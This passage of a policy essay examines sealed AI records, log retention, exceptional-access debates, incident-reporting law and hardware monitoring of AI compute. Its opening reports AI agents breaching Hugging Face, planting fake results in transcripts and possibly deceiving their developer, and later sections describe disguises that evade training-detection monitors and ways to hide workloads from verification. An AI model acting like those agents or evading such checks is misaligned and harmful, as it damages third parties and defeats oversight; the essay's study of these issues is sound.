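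A sealed system might still have prevented the attack. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such a monitor is software and could run inside a TEE. Its alert would let staff stop the agents, but they would need access to some of the sealed data to understand what the agents had been doing.

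### Leaving the records with the customer

In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs for business customers, the customer may hold the only copy of the records. Sanchit Vir Gogia, the analyst who compared the two, told CBINEWS that zero retention shifts the burden of forensic work rather than removing it. That fairly describes a bank with a large security team, but many other customers would leave some of the work undone.

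Hugging Face had trouble investigating the attack even though it is a technically strong company. The Record reports that restrictions on hosted AI models blocked its forensic work because the evidence contained attack commands. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, and OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into a programme that lifts such restrictions for trusted users. METR ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which then gave it a version of the model without them. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. A small clinic that discovers its scheduling agent has been breaking into other people's systems would need the same kind of help, and would have to find it during an emergency.

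Storing transcripts costs much less than analyzing them. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, at about four bytes per token, they would take up 26 GB, which fits on a phone. METR's analysis required $400,000 of computing and six days of work by three people who already knew the subject, and it covered only one week of the agents' activity.

The customer's copy may also be incomplete, since OpenAI's Private Safety Processing stores only flagged exchanges and a sample of the rest. Gogia says this is not a forensic record for the business, and that OpenAI has never claimed it is. A customer who wants a forensic record has to log everything in its own software, which already handles every prompt and answer. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards store more, but those logs too would normally lack the raw reasoning.

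A customer may not want to share what it finds, and OpenAI lets it decide. Even a customer whose key was stolen may worry about what else is in the logs, and a company whose own agent attacked somebody has a strong reason to say as little as possible.

OpenAI published its incident two days after its own alert, and it deserves credit for letting outsiders read so much. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and told the FBI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. OpenAI also kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR writes that while drafting, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. A customer with no ties to outside researchers and under no public pressure would probably disclose less.

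Both companies' 30-day retention period is another difficulty. OpenAI's agents posted their first message for one another on 12 May, and the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. Under a 30-day limit, the oldest record left that day would have dated from 20 June, and more than a month of earlier messages would have been automatically deleted. By METR's last visit in mid-August, the records of the attack itself would also have been gone, unless someone had stopped the deletion. A 30-day limit can work if people notice incidents quickly and someone with the authority to freeze the records does so at once. When customers hold the logs, they have that authority.

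The customer could also alter its logs. Cloud companies sell storage that prevents changes before a set date, and a provider could keep a fingerprint of each record, without the text, to recognise altered copies later. Neither measure helps if the record was false from the start, like the 96 transcripts in which METR found planted results. Those were small tests and easy to spot. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out. To catch a good forgery, an investigator needs a second record from a system that the agent could not reach, such as the log of a service the agent contacted.

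### What the law requires companies to record

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A high-risk system that records nothing would break this rule even if it ran in a perfect TEE. But for most of these systems, the Act does not say that the log must contain prompts and answers, so a record of times, versions and errors might comply but be of little use to an investigator.

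The second set covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires their developers to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, but not to keep users' conversations. The Act's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports and calls for developers to keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years.

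California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers that fail to report can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It contains no general duty to log how people use a model.

| Rule | When it applies | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
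| AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Under the code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
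| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them. The start date in the first row is for the logging duties. The duty to report incidents covers the same category of systems, so in practice it is probably postponed too.

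These deadlines are short compared with the time an investigation takes. If the five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's first report was due around 25 July, four days before METR's researchers arrived. A first report will usually rely on alerts and server logs, which remain available when conversations are sealed. The conversations become important in later reports, when regulators want to know the cause.

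The European rules may not have covered this incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that they may not reach the internal model that did most of the work. The Act excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. However, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal research finding that the Act applies to systems that companies use internally, with only narrow exceptions. It adds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties operate while a model is running.

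If the internal model falls outside the Act, OpenAI's own policies have to cover it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the Act. Where its practices go beyond the law, the company relies on an older internal framework, which it can change whenever it likes.

SB 53 has a different gap, and sealed records would widen it. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, but one part covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether the July incident fits depends partly on whom the agents meant to deceive, which METR learned from their reasoning. A developer that could not open the transcripts might not be able to tell whether it had to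 report such an incident.

Authorities can also ask for records directly. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for more details of the incident and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. A subpoena can only obtain records that exist. American courts can penalise a party that destroys electronic evidence when it should have expected a lawsuit, but they do not normally punish a company for never making a record. A provider that chose a TEE with no storage years before an incident would therefore be much safer legally than one that deleted its logs the week after.

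### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

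The judges relied on removing names and on a court order restricting who may see the material. These measures do protect users, but people share details in conversations that can identify them without a name. Nearly all of these users had no connection with the dispute. The publishers reasonably argued that a defendant should not decide which evidence is relevant. Safety investigators could make the same argument, since METR's understanding changed once it had more than the transcripts OpenAI had first selected.

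By contrast, the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary, and in many cases erase it when the person asks. It makes exceptions for legal claims and for duties under EU or national law. An American court order is not in itself such a duty, so a company with European users can be ordered to keep conversations that it would otherwise have to delete.

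The AI Act partly avoids this conflict because its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Each company must therefore judge how much personal data its logs may contain. A cautious lawyer will recommend keeping less, which may later leave an investigator without data they need. Ansari describes the law on monitoring at this stage as underdeveloped compared with the technology, and notes that checking individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that checking training runs does not.

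A company can reduce the conflict between privacy and investigation by deleting records on a short schedule and preserving only the relevant ones when something goes wrong. The records must still exist when the incident is discovered, so this can work with encrypted logs that expire after 30 days but not with a TEE that keeps no records.

The order over the 20 million conversations may make the second option more attractive. OpenAI said in response to the lawsuit that its long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device, so that even OpenAI could not read private conversations. It presented this as protection against demands like the publishers'. If OpenAI does this without some way to open a record after a serious incident, safety investigators will not be able to read the conversations either.

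## Privileged access to sealed records

Privileged access is a defined way for an authorised person to read data that is otherwise sealed. For example, OpenAI could encrypt ChatGPT conversations on users' devices and still build in a way to open one after a serious incident. Apple rules out privileged access on its AI servers. Other companies and researchers have published four forms of it, which differ mainly in who can open a record.

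| Form | Who can open what | Who learns of it | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's key, used under rules | Approved staff, any record the rules cover | The provider, and the customer if the provider reports it | An insider or intruder reads more than the rules allow, or the provider loosens the rules |
| Customer's choice to disclose | The customer, all its own records; outsiders, only what it hands over | The customer and whoever it tells | A guilty customer discloses nothing, or only what helps its case |
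| Key split among several parties | Enough holders acting together, every record under that key | The holders who take part; others only if the rules require it | Holders collude, or one government compels enough of them |
| Approved questions inside a TEE | Nobody reads the text; the questioner gets an answer | Whoever approves the question, and others if the program logs it | Many narrow answers add up, or the approvers accept broader questions |

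Anthropic's human reviewers work under rules like those in the first row. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing let the customer decide what to disclose. In Anthropic's announcement, one customer says of its logs that "they don't go anywhere else unless we want them to".

A key can be split into three shares so that any two holders can recover it but no single holder can. Suppose the key is 7, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 11. Someone picks a random number, say 5, and hands out the shares. The user gets 7 + 5·1 = 12, which leaves 1. The provider gets 7 + 5·2 = 17, which leaves 6. An independent body gets 7 + 5·3 = 22, which leaves 0. The provider learns nothing about the key from its 6 alone, because every possible key from 0 to 10 fits some choice of random number. Together, the user and the provider can subtract 1 from 6 to find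 the random number, 5, and then subtract 5 from 1 to get −4, which becomes 7 when they add 11.

If thieves have a 5% chance of breaking into each of the three holders in a given year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance that they get at least two shares is 3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. That is roughly a seventh of the risk of keeping one key in one place. The benefit shrinks if the holders run the same software or answer to the same court.

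In 1993 the US government proposed a split key for the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every key. Few people bought the chip, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could defeat the government's access and still encrypt calls. None of the AI services discussed so far has announced a split key for its users' conversations.

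Investigators could learn a lot from a TEE that answers only approved questions, even if each answer reveals little. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ cases, or just over a million, so an investigator could use them to pick one person out of a large city. Software can also apply a question to every user as easily as to one suspect. The attested program would need to limit how many questions investigators may ask and whose records each question covers.

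### What Anthropic's reviewers may do

When Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026, it also published controls on human review. Employees could read a retained conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations using tools that blocked exporting, copying and downloading. A log recorded every access, and reviewers could not suppress or change its entries.

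These are sensible protections against an ordinary insider. Blocking downloads keeps a reviewer from leaving with a month of a bank's code, but it doesn't stop them from remembering or photographing what is on the screen. The log deters snooping only if someone other than the reviewers looks at it.

Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feature that lets business customers see when its employees have viewed their content. For each view, the customer receives a notice within two business days giving the time, the message's identifier, the reason, and the employee's team, but not the employee's name. A customer who has kept the identifiers can look up which prompt the employee read. Employees may view content for a safety or usage-policy investigation, or while investigating an incident that affects the customer. Anthropic may preserve content for a policy investigation or as evidence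 for a child-safety report.

Anthropic is also testing a signed, append-only log for each customer. The customer can check that nobody has altered or removed an entry, but not that every view was logged, because that depends on Anthropic's internal tools reporting each view.

The feature covers traffic through Anthropic's API, including Claude Code when used with an API key, for organisations that ask for it and qualify. It does not cover consumer plans, business seats on claude.ai, Amazon Bedrock, Google's managed service or Microsoft Foundry. Someone who discusses their marriage with Claude on a personal account gets no such notice if a reviewer reads the conversation.

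Notifying the customer is a problem if the customer is the suspect. A criminal organisation would learn within two business days that a reviewer had read a particular message for safety reasons. If it managed its own encryption key, it could then disable the key. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, the company would lose the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour. Anthropic therefore re-encrypts the content it needs for an investigation outside the customer's key. It notifies the customer of this too, but the customer can no longer block access to the preserved copy. Any content Anthropic had not preserved before losing access would be unavailable to investigators.

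The published rules have become looser since June. Anthropic's current page keeps the small group of reviewers and the log but no longer mentions tools that block copying. The June text gave two definite grounds for review, whereas the current text gives an example, a flag for "potential harm", and omits the word "serious". Anthropic may just have shortened the page, and the tools may still be in place, but a customer who relied on them would have to ask Anthropic.

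### The case against exceptional access

Governments and cryptographers have argued about similar arrangements for decades. In the encryption debate, exceptional access means giving the authorities a way to read communications that encryption would otherwise hide. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, opposed demands that companies build it. Eleven of the 15 authors returned to the subject six years later, when governments and companies were considering software that checks content on the user's own device (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*). The combined case has four premises:

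1. A route for authorised people is a target for everyone else.
2. Once the route exists, people find more uses for it.
3. Nobody can confine it to governments that respect the law.
4. Serious offenders can avoid it.

If all four are true, exceptional access exposes a great many innocent people and catches mostly careless criminals.

There is good evidence that access routes attract attackers. *Keys Under Doormats* points out that exceptional access would make developers give up forward secrecy, the practice of changing and discarding keys so that someone who steals today's key can't read yesterday's messages. It would also make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more hidden flaws. In *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, Green (2025) gives a later example: Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, broke into systems that American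 phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

*Bugs in our Pockets* is mainly about the worry over growing use. It examines client-side scanning, in which software on a phone or computer checks content before encrypting it or after decrypting it. In a version Apple proposed in August 2021, a phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a fingerprint that tolerates small changes such as resizing, and compare it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. Users could avoid the check by not backing up their photos to Apple's iCloud.

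The paper accepts that Apple had excellent engineers and did its best, but concludes that only policy would limit the list of fingerprints to child abuse material, and that a software update would be enough to extend the scanning beyond pictures. The European Union already wanted to include terrorism and organised crime, and a draft British law would have required services to block some legal speech. Apple later dropped its plan, so the paper's conclusions were never tested on that system.

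Access is hard to limit to lawful states because a company that can open records for a Canadian court can also open them for a secret police force, and it may have employees in the police force's country to protect. Signal (2024), which runs an encrypted messaging app, published a speech in which its president, Meredith Whittaker, argued that nobody can undermine a network in one place without corrupting it everywhere. Her example was a British law that could harm Belarus's government in exile.

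Skilled offenders can avoid a scanner by using other software or by altering an image enough to change its fingerprint, but police still catch many careless ones.

### What police and child-safety bodies reply

Law enforcement agencies argue that encryption keeps them from evidence they have a legal right to obtain. In October 2020, ministers from the United States, Britain and five other countries issued a joint statement that supported strong encryption but asked companies to provide readable content when the law authorises it. Judges can order searches of houses and bank accounts, and the agencies think warrants should cover conversations too.

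The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain maintain lists of known abuse images and receive reports from services that find matches. A service that can't see any pictures can't find matches to report, and a small child is unlikely to report the abuse. Supporters of client-side scanning present it as a compromise because the encryption stays intact and little or nothing leaves the device unless there is a match.

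This reply shows that refusing access also has victims, but not that any of the four premises is false. Someone could accept all four and still favour scanning for known abuse images, where a person can confirm a match by looking. Scanning text is much harder to defend, because a classifier has to infer what the writer meant, and a novelist and a murderer may ask for the same scene.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in a mass shooting that raised the same question about AI. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted the attacker had discussed the attack with ChatGPT, and that the company had chosen not to alert the authorities.

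Both sides can cite this case. OpenAI could read the conversations, so better access would not have changed the outcome, though a different rule about when to call the police might have. But a provider that had sealed the conversations could not have read them to decide whether to call. An automatic rule would also have drawbacks, since many people write about violence because they are afraid, angry or working on a screenplay.

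### When the provider's model is one end of the conversation

A messaging company such as Signal carries text between people and has no part in writing it, even when a criminal uses the service to send a ransom note. An AI provider's model is one end of the conversation. It has to process the user's words in order to answer, and it also writes text of its own, which might include the ransom note.

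This gives the provider a good reason to control what happens inside the conversation. It can train the model to refuse to write the note, or to urge a desperate user to call a helpline, without revealing anything to outsiders. It is a much weaker reason to store or report the conversation. Thieves want an archive whether or not a model wrote half of it, and a government can demand AI conversations as easily as messages between people. So the old argument applies almost fully to records and reports, but hardly at all to refusals.

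Users may not think of the model as the company's end. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, people often treat AI assistants as personal tools, although the assistants belong to corporations that control access to the data.

Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal and now runs a private chatbot called Confer, makes a similar complaint. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that a chat with an assistant feels like talking to a friend but is really "a huge group chat". He objects to companies scoring everything users do and sending the worst of it to human reviewers. He would rather have developers monitor the general models, using narrow models that are each trained to recognise one kind of bad behaviour.

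That is a good way to catch an agent that breaks out of its test environment. It works less well against a person who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests, because the model may respond properly to each one. A model's answers also reveal a lot about the user. A monitor that reads "here is how you could tell your husband about the diagnosis" learns about the user's marriage and health, even if it is only watching the model.

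### A private diary

The privacy argument is strongest for a diary assistant, like the sealed journal application described earlier. The user writes about illness, family and perhaps a crime, and expects no one to read it. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* argues that someone who doesn't feel safe asking an assistant about a worrying symptom may not ask. That harm is real, though it doesn't appear in any company's misuse statistics.

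*Bugs in our Pockets* proposes that a system split between a device and a server should be treated like the user's own device if people are meant to use it as a private space, whatever technology it runs on. A sealed diary meets that condition. A checker in its TEE that reported users to the provider would therefore be equivalent to client-side scanning, even though it ran away from the user's device, and the objections to Apple's plan would apply to it.

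The provider can also make a diary less dangerous without reading it by limiting the model's capabilities, since a diary doesn't need a frontier model that can run code or browse the web. Meta's Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant, takes a step in this direction. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), it accepts and generates only text.

The remaining danger is a user who plans to hurt someone. The model can refuse to help and try to talk the user out of it, but a provider that seals the diary will sometimes miss a plan like the one in Tumbler Ridge. Sealing is probably still the right choice for a text-only diary. It would be harder to defend if the service also offered an agent that could break into computers.

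Some people who hold other people's secrets don't want to rely on any provider. In a post that borrows the title of Green's essay, *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, the head of technology at a non-profit newsroom describes banning hosted AI models for reporting notes and information about sources. One reason is that a criminal subpoena could force a provider to hand over the data without the newsroom ever finding out.

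### A bank's coding agent

Almost none of this applies to a bank's coding agent. The agent's records contain code and commands, and they belong to the bank rather than to the employee who typed the request. When the bank's security team opens the log, it is reading the bank's own records, so this is not exceptional access. Anthropic notes that large businesses have long monitored their own staff for insider risk.

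The premise about targets still holds, because the bank's log is worth stealing. The other premises matter less, because regulators can already inspect a bank, and its lawyers can resist an excessive demand better than a diarist can. A reviewer at the provider would create a second route to the log, so the bank has reason to refuse one if its own team reviews the log properly.

The bank should worry more about losing the records than about who reads them. Anthropic warns that if a customer deletes its key, the data cannot be recovered. An employee who used the agent for theft and also controlled the key could destroy the evidence by deleting it. The bank could guard against this by splitting the key or, more simply, by requiring two people to approve any change to it.

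### An assistant inside an encrypted chat

In an encrypted group chat, the participants are the ends of the conversation, and the model is not. One participant brings the model in and shares what everybody else has written. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy, which lets people prevent this in sensitive chats. Meta also plans a feature called Side Chat, which will let a user get private help from Meta AI with the context of a conversation without disrupting it. The other participants may therefore not notice that their messages have gone to a model.

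Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, a study from New York University and Cornell, asks whether such features are compatible with end-to-end encryption. It uses a strict definition. Nobody except the sender and the intended recipients may learn anything about a message, not even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. From this, the study derives four recommendations:

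- Companies should not use encrypted content to train AI models that other people share.
- AI features should process messages on the user's device where possible. If a server does it, no third party may see or use the content, or anything derived from it, without breaking encryption, and the service may use it only to fulfil that user's requests.
- A company should not claim without qualification to offer end-to-end encryption if a third party uses message content by default.
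- AI features should generally be off until users give meaningful consent, which in a group may have to come from more than one person.

The second recommendation rules out the safety signals that OpenAI and Anthropic use for businesses, because a label such as "cyber, high severity" is derived from the text and the user didn't ask for it. The recommendation allows refusals because only the user sees them. A messaging service could therefore meet the study's standard with a model that declines to help with a crime, but not with one that reports the crime.

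There is a practical reason to be this strict in messaging. If an assistant were on by default in every chat and its TEE reported suspicious text, every message would pass through a reporting classifier. This would amount to client-side scanning moved to a server, and a company could introduce it as a convenient summary feature.

Several of the same researchers also doubt that a TEE can provide the privacy that users of encrypted messaging expect. *AI Assistants*, by De Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, calls a TEE a significant improvement over processing plaintext on an ordinary server, but no substitute for end-to-end encryption. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, by a technologist who also writes for the American Civil Liberties Union, more bluntly calls the promises of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself, and recommends running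 the AI locally.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) similarly wants messaging apps to prevent AI features from leaking content automatically and to give users an accessible way to turn off AI access. It also says that AI built into a phone's operating system should reach encrypted conversations only if the user opts in. Running the model locally doesn't keep AI out of those conversations, since software on the phone can read the screen after the app decrypts a message. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, reports that Google and Apple have both released features that can read what an app displays. In November 2026, Signal updated its mobile apps to limit this access by default.

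### Whether one bit is too much

Supporters of checks inside TEEs share some of these fears. Gloria Z counts the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst possible failures, and wants the filters inside TEEs partly for that reason. Much of the apparent conflict comes from a difference in setting, since Gloria Z writes about AI services in general, while EFF and the university researchers mostly write about messages between people. Someone could consistently support checks on a bank's AI agent while opposing them in a family group chat.

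Under Knodel and colleagues' definition, disclosing even a single bit about a message breaks the guarantee. Those who favour TEE checks can accept disclosing a bit if everyone can see the rule that releases it. The second view seems more reasonable for an AI agent with dangerous abilities, because the alternatives are no warning at all or a reviewer who reads everything.

Attestation also partly addresses the worry that access will expand to new uses. Apple's critics feared that users would be unable to tell what had been added to a secret list. If the rule for what may leave the TEE is part of a published, attested program, adding a category leaves a trace in the public log. But providers would still have to obey a law that required them to report "extremism", even though the change would be visible in the log from the first day.

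## What cloud operators and governments can see of a sealed workload

A government can sometimes oversee AI without reading conversations. It may only want to know who is using thousands of AI chips and whether they are training a large model. The company that owns the machines can determine some of this from the outside, even if the customer has sealed the work inside a TEE.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

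*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes duties for companies that rent out computing power, similar to banks' duties to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. These companies would secure the models on their machines, keep records of use, check what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. The proposal targets the few customers who rent enough chips to build a frontier model, so it would hardly affect a hospital that summarises patient notes.

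A cloud company would verify a large customer's identity, ask what the chips are for, and compare the answer with the traces the workload leaves. If the customer had declared several small models and the traces looked like one big training run, the company would ask for an explanation and could alert the regulator.

US policy was moving this way when the paper appeared. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). It also required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

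The US government has since returned to part of the idea through export controls. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it says is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in a third country (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The law firm says the rule took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay.

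To comply, an operator has to know who owns its customers, which was the first part of the 2024 proposal. The licence depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, so a TEE does little to weaken the rule, and less than a convincing front company would.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report. None of them has an independent technical way to check those figures.

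### What an operator still sees

The table draws on Heim and colleagues' list of what cloud companies collect. The TEE column assumes nobody has broken the hardware's protections.

| Information | Ordinary customer | Customer in a TEE | How a customer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Visible | Visible | False details or a front company |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Visible | Visible | Hardly at all, since the operator supplies the chips |
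| Power use and network volume | Visible | Visible | Reshape the work, usually at a cost in speed |
| Readings from the chip, such as how busy its cores are | Often visible | Perhaps only if the sealed software passes them on | Reshape the work or falsify the readings |
| Code, data and weights | Within reach, but normally off limits | Hidden | Not applicable |

Cloud companies usually don't inspect their customers' code and data, so a TEE changes everyday monitoring less than one might expect. It mainly removes their ability to look more closely when there is a court order or strong suspicion.

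A cloud operator can calculate the most computation a sealed workload could have done from its chip-hours and the chips' maximum speed. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. The customer can have done at most 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 seconds, or about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Whatever ran inside the TEE, the customer can't have crossed the old American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations on these machines, but could have crossed the European threshold of 10²⁵ in under 12 days.

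Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. It gives only an upper limit, because the customer may have trained twenty small models or served a chatbot instead. A customer can also split a job among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, a large open model, could have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. The companies would have to share their records to notice the split.

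### Telling training from inference

Training draws power in a different pattern from inference. After each pass through the model, a chip that is training makes a backward pass to work out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. It then updates the weights, a step whose speed depends mostly on how fast memory can deliver data, so power use briefly dips. In a large cluster, the chips also exchange results about once a second, and the whole building's power use rises and falls in step.

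Researchers have tested how well an observer could use these patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used once-a-second readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as temperature and power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cable of a single H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but trained its software only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole site.

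| Study | What it covered | Main result | Result against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on 9 types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 17 language models and 25 other workloads on one GPU | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of one small model on one GPU | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | Found all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference |
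| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data only | At least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs over a day |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69%. The hardest one to detect was mixing inference with short bursts of training on a small add-on to the model, which also limits what the training can change. In the site simulation, the best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but small-scale tests suggested that the operator would need 93 to 267% more computation to get an equally good model. A government determined to cheat might still accept the extra computation.

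False alarms are also a problem. A site produces 288 five-minute observations a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms daily. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's observations, they could set the rate at 0.1% per run.

Kimpson's method for a single chip also requires a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the recording, the software learns to accept training. In one test, 340 five-second samples of permitted work set the threshold for an alarm. Adding 18 samples of training to these reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The software still caught over 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with undisguised training would have thought it was working.

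None of these studies seems to have tested a GPU in confidential mode. A clamp on a cable should still work, since encrypting data doesn't hide the current. The built-in readings are more doubtful, because in a sealed machine they would probably come from software that the customer controls. Rahman and Tajdari's assumption that nobody can falsify them may therefore not hold.

A good enough sensor can also reveal what the seal is meant to hide. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used similar traces to recover a model's structure and weights, or even a user's text. An overseer should therefore use the slowest sensor that works. Their probe took 10 million readings a second, but the software did nearly as well with one reading in 256. The simulated site meter needed only two readings a second.

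Even a perfect result would show only that a job was inference, not whether the user wanted help with something harmful. These traces can help enforce limits on training but are of little use for detecting misuse.

### Attesting to a regulator

The hardware that hides a workload from its operator can also prove facts about that workload to a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this "detailed workload verification". A developer might prove a test result, as in Attestable Audits, or show that it left a prohibited dataset out of training or stayed below a limit on computation.

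Gloria Z describes how this might work under a treaty. A company declares that a data centre only runs inference on approved models. For each job, it logs the time and fingerprints of the model, input and output, rather than the model and text themselves. Inspectors then have to verify that the entries are accurate, the jobs followed the rules, and the log is complete.

Attestation can help with accuracy and rule-following, but completeness is much harder to verify because the operator can start another virtual machine beside the approved one and run a different model on it without monitoring. The two machines are sealed off from each other, so the approved one can't detect the second one.

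Diverting a small share of a site's chips may be enough to reach a proposed treaty limit on computation. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the operator diverts 1% of them. Those 100 chips would take about 116 days to do 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Power measurements could close part of this gap. If the log shows a chip serving a chatbot but its current looks like training, inspectors have a reason to visit. They would probably notice 100 chips that did nothing but train. They might miss the same work spread over all 10,000 chips, where it would take about 1% of each chip's time. When Kimpson ran training and inference side by side on one chip, training had at least a quarter of the time, so those tests don't show whether a much smaller share can be detected.

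### Which tools are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, classifying the work of cooperative customers, physical inspection, closing a customer's account, export controls |
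| Near-term | Know-your-customer rules, locating chips by signal delay, a chip registry, classification that resists disguise, attestation built on commercial TEEs |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, TEE attestation of AI workloads to a standard that regulators could rely on, cryptographic proof of training, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, limits on networking built into chips |

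The tools that are ready mostly suit a government dealing with companies on its own territory, while a treaty between rival states would depend more on tools that still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

Some of these ratings are already a little out of date. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate disguise, or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since begun to do both. Ansari also described TEEs' inability to span several GPUs as a central limitation, but the Pour Demain and Tinfoil trial used eight. Frontier training uses thousands, so TEE attestation of a whole training run probably still needs research.

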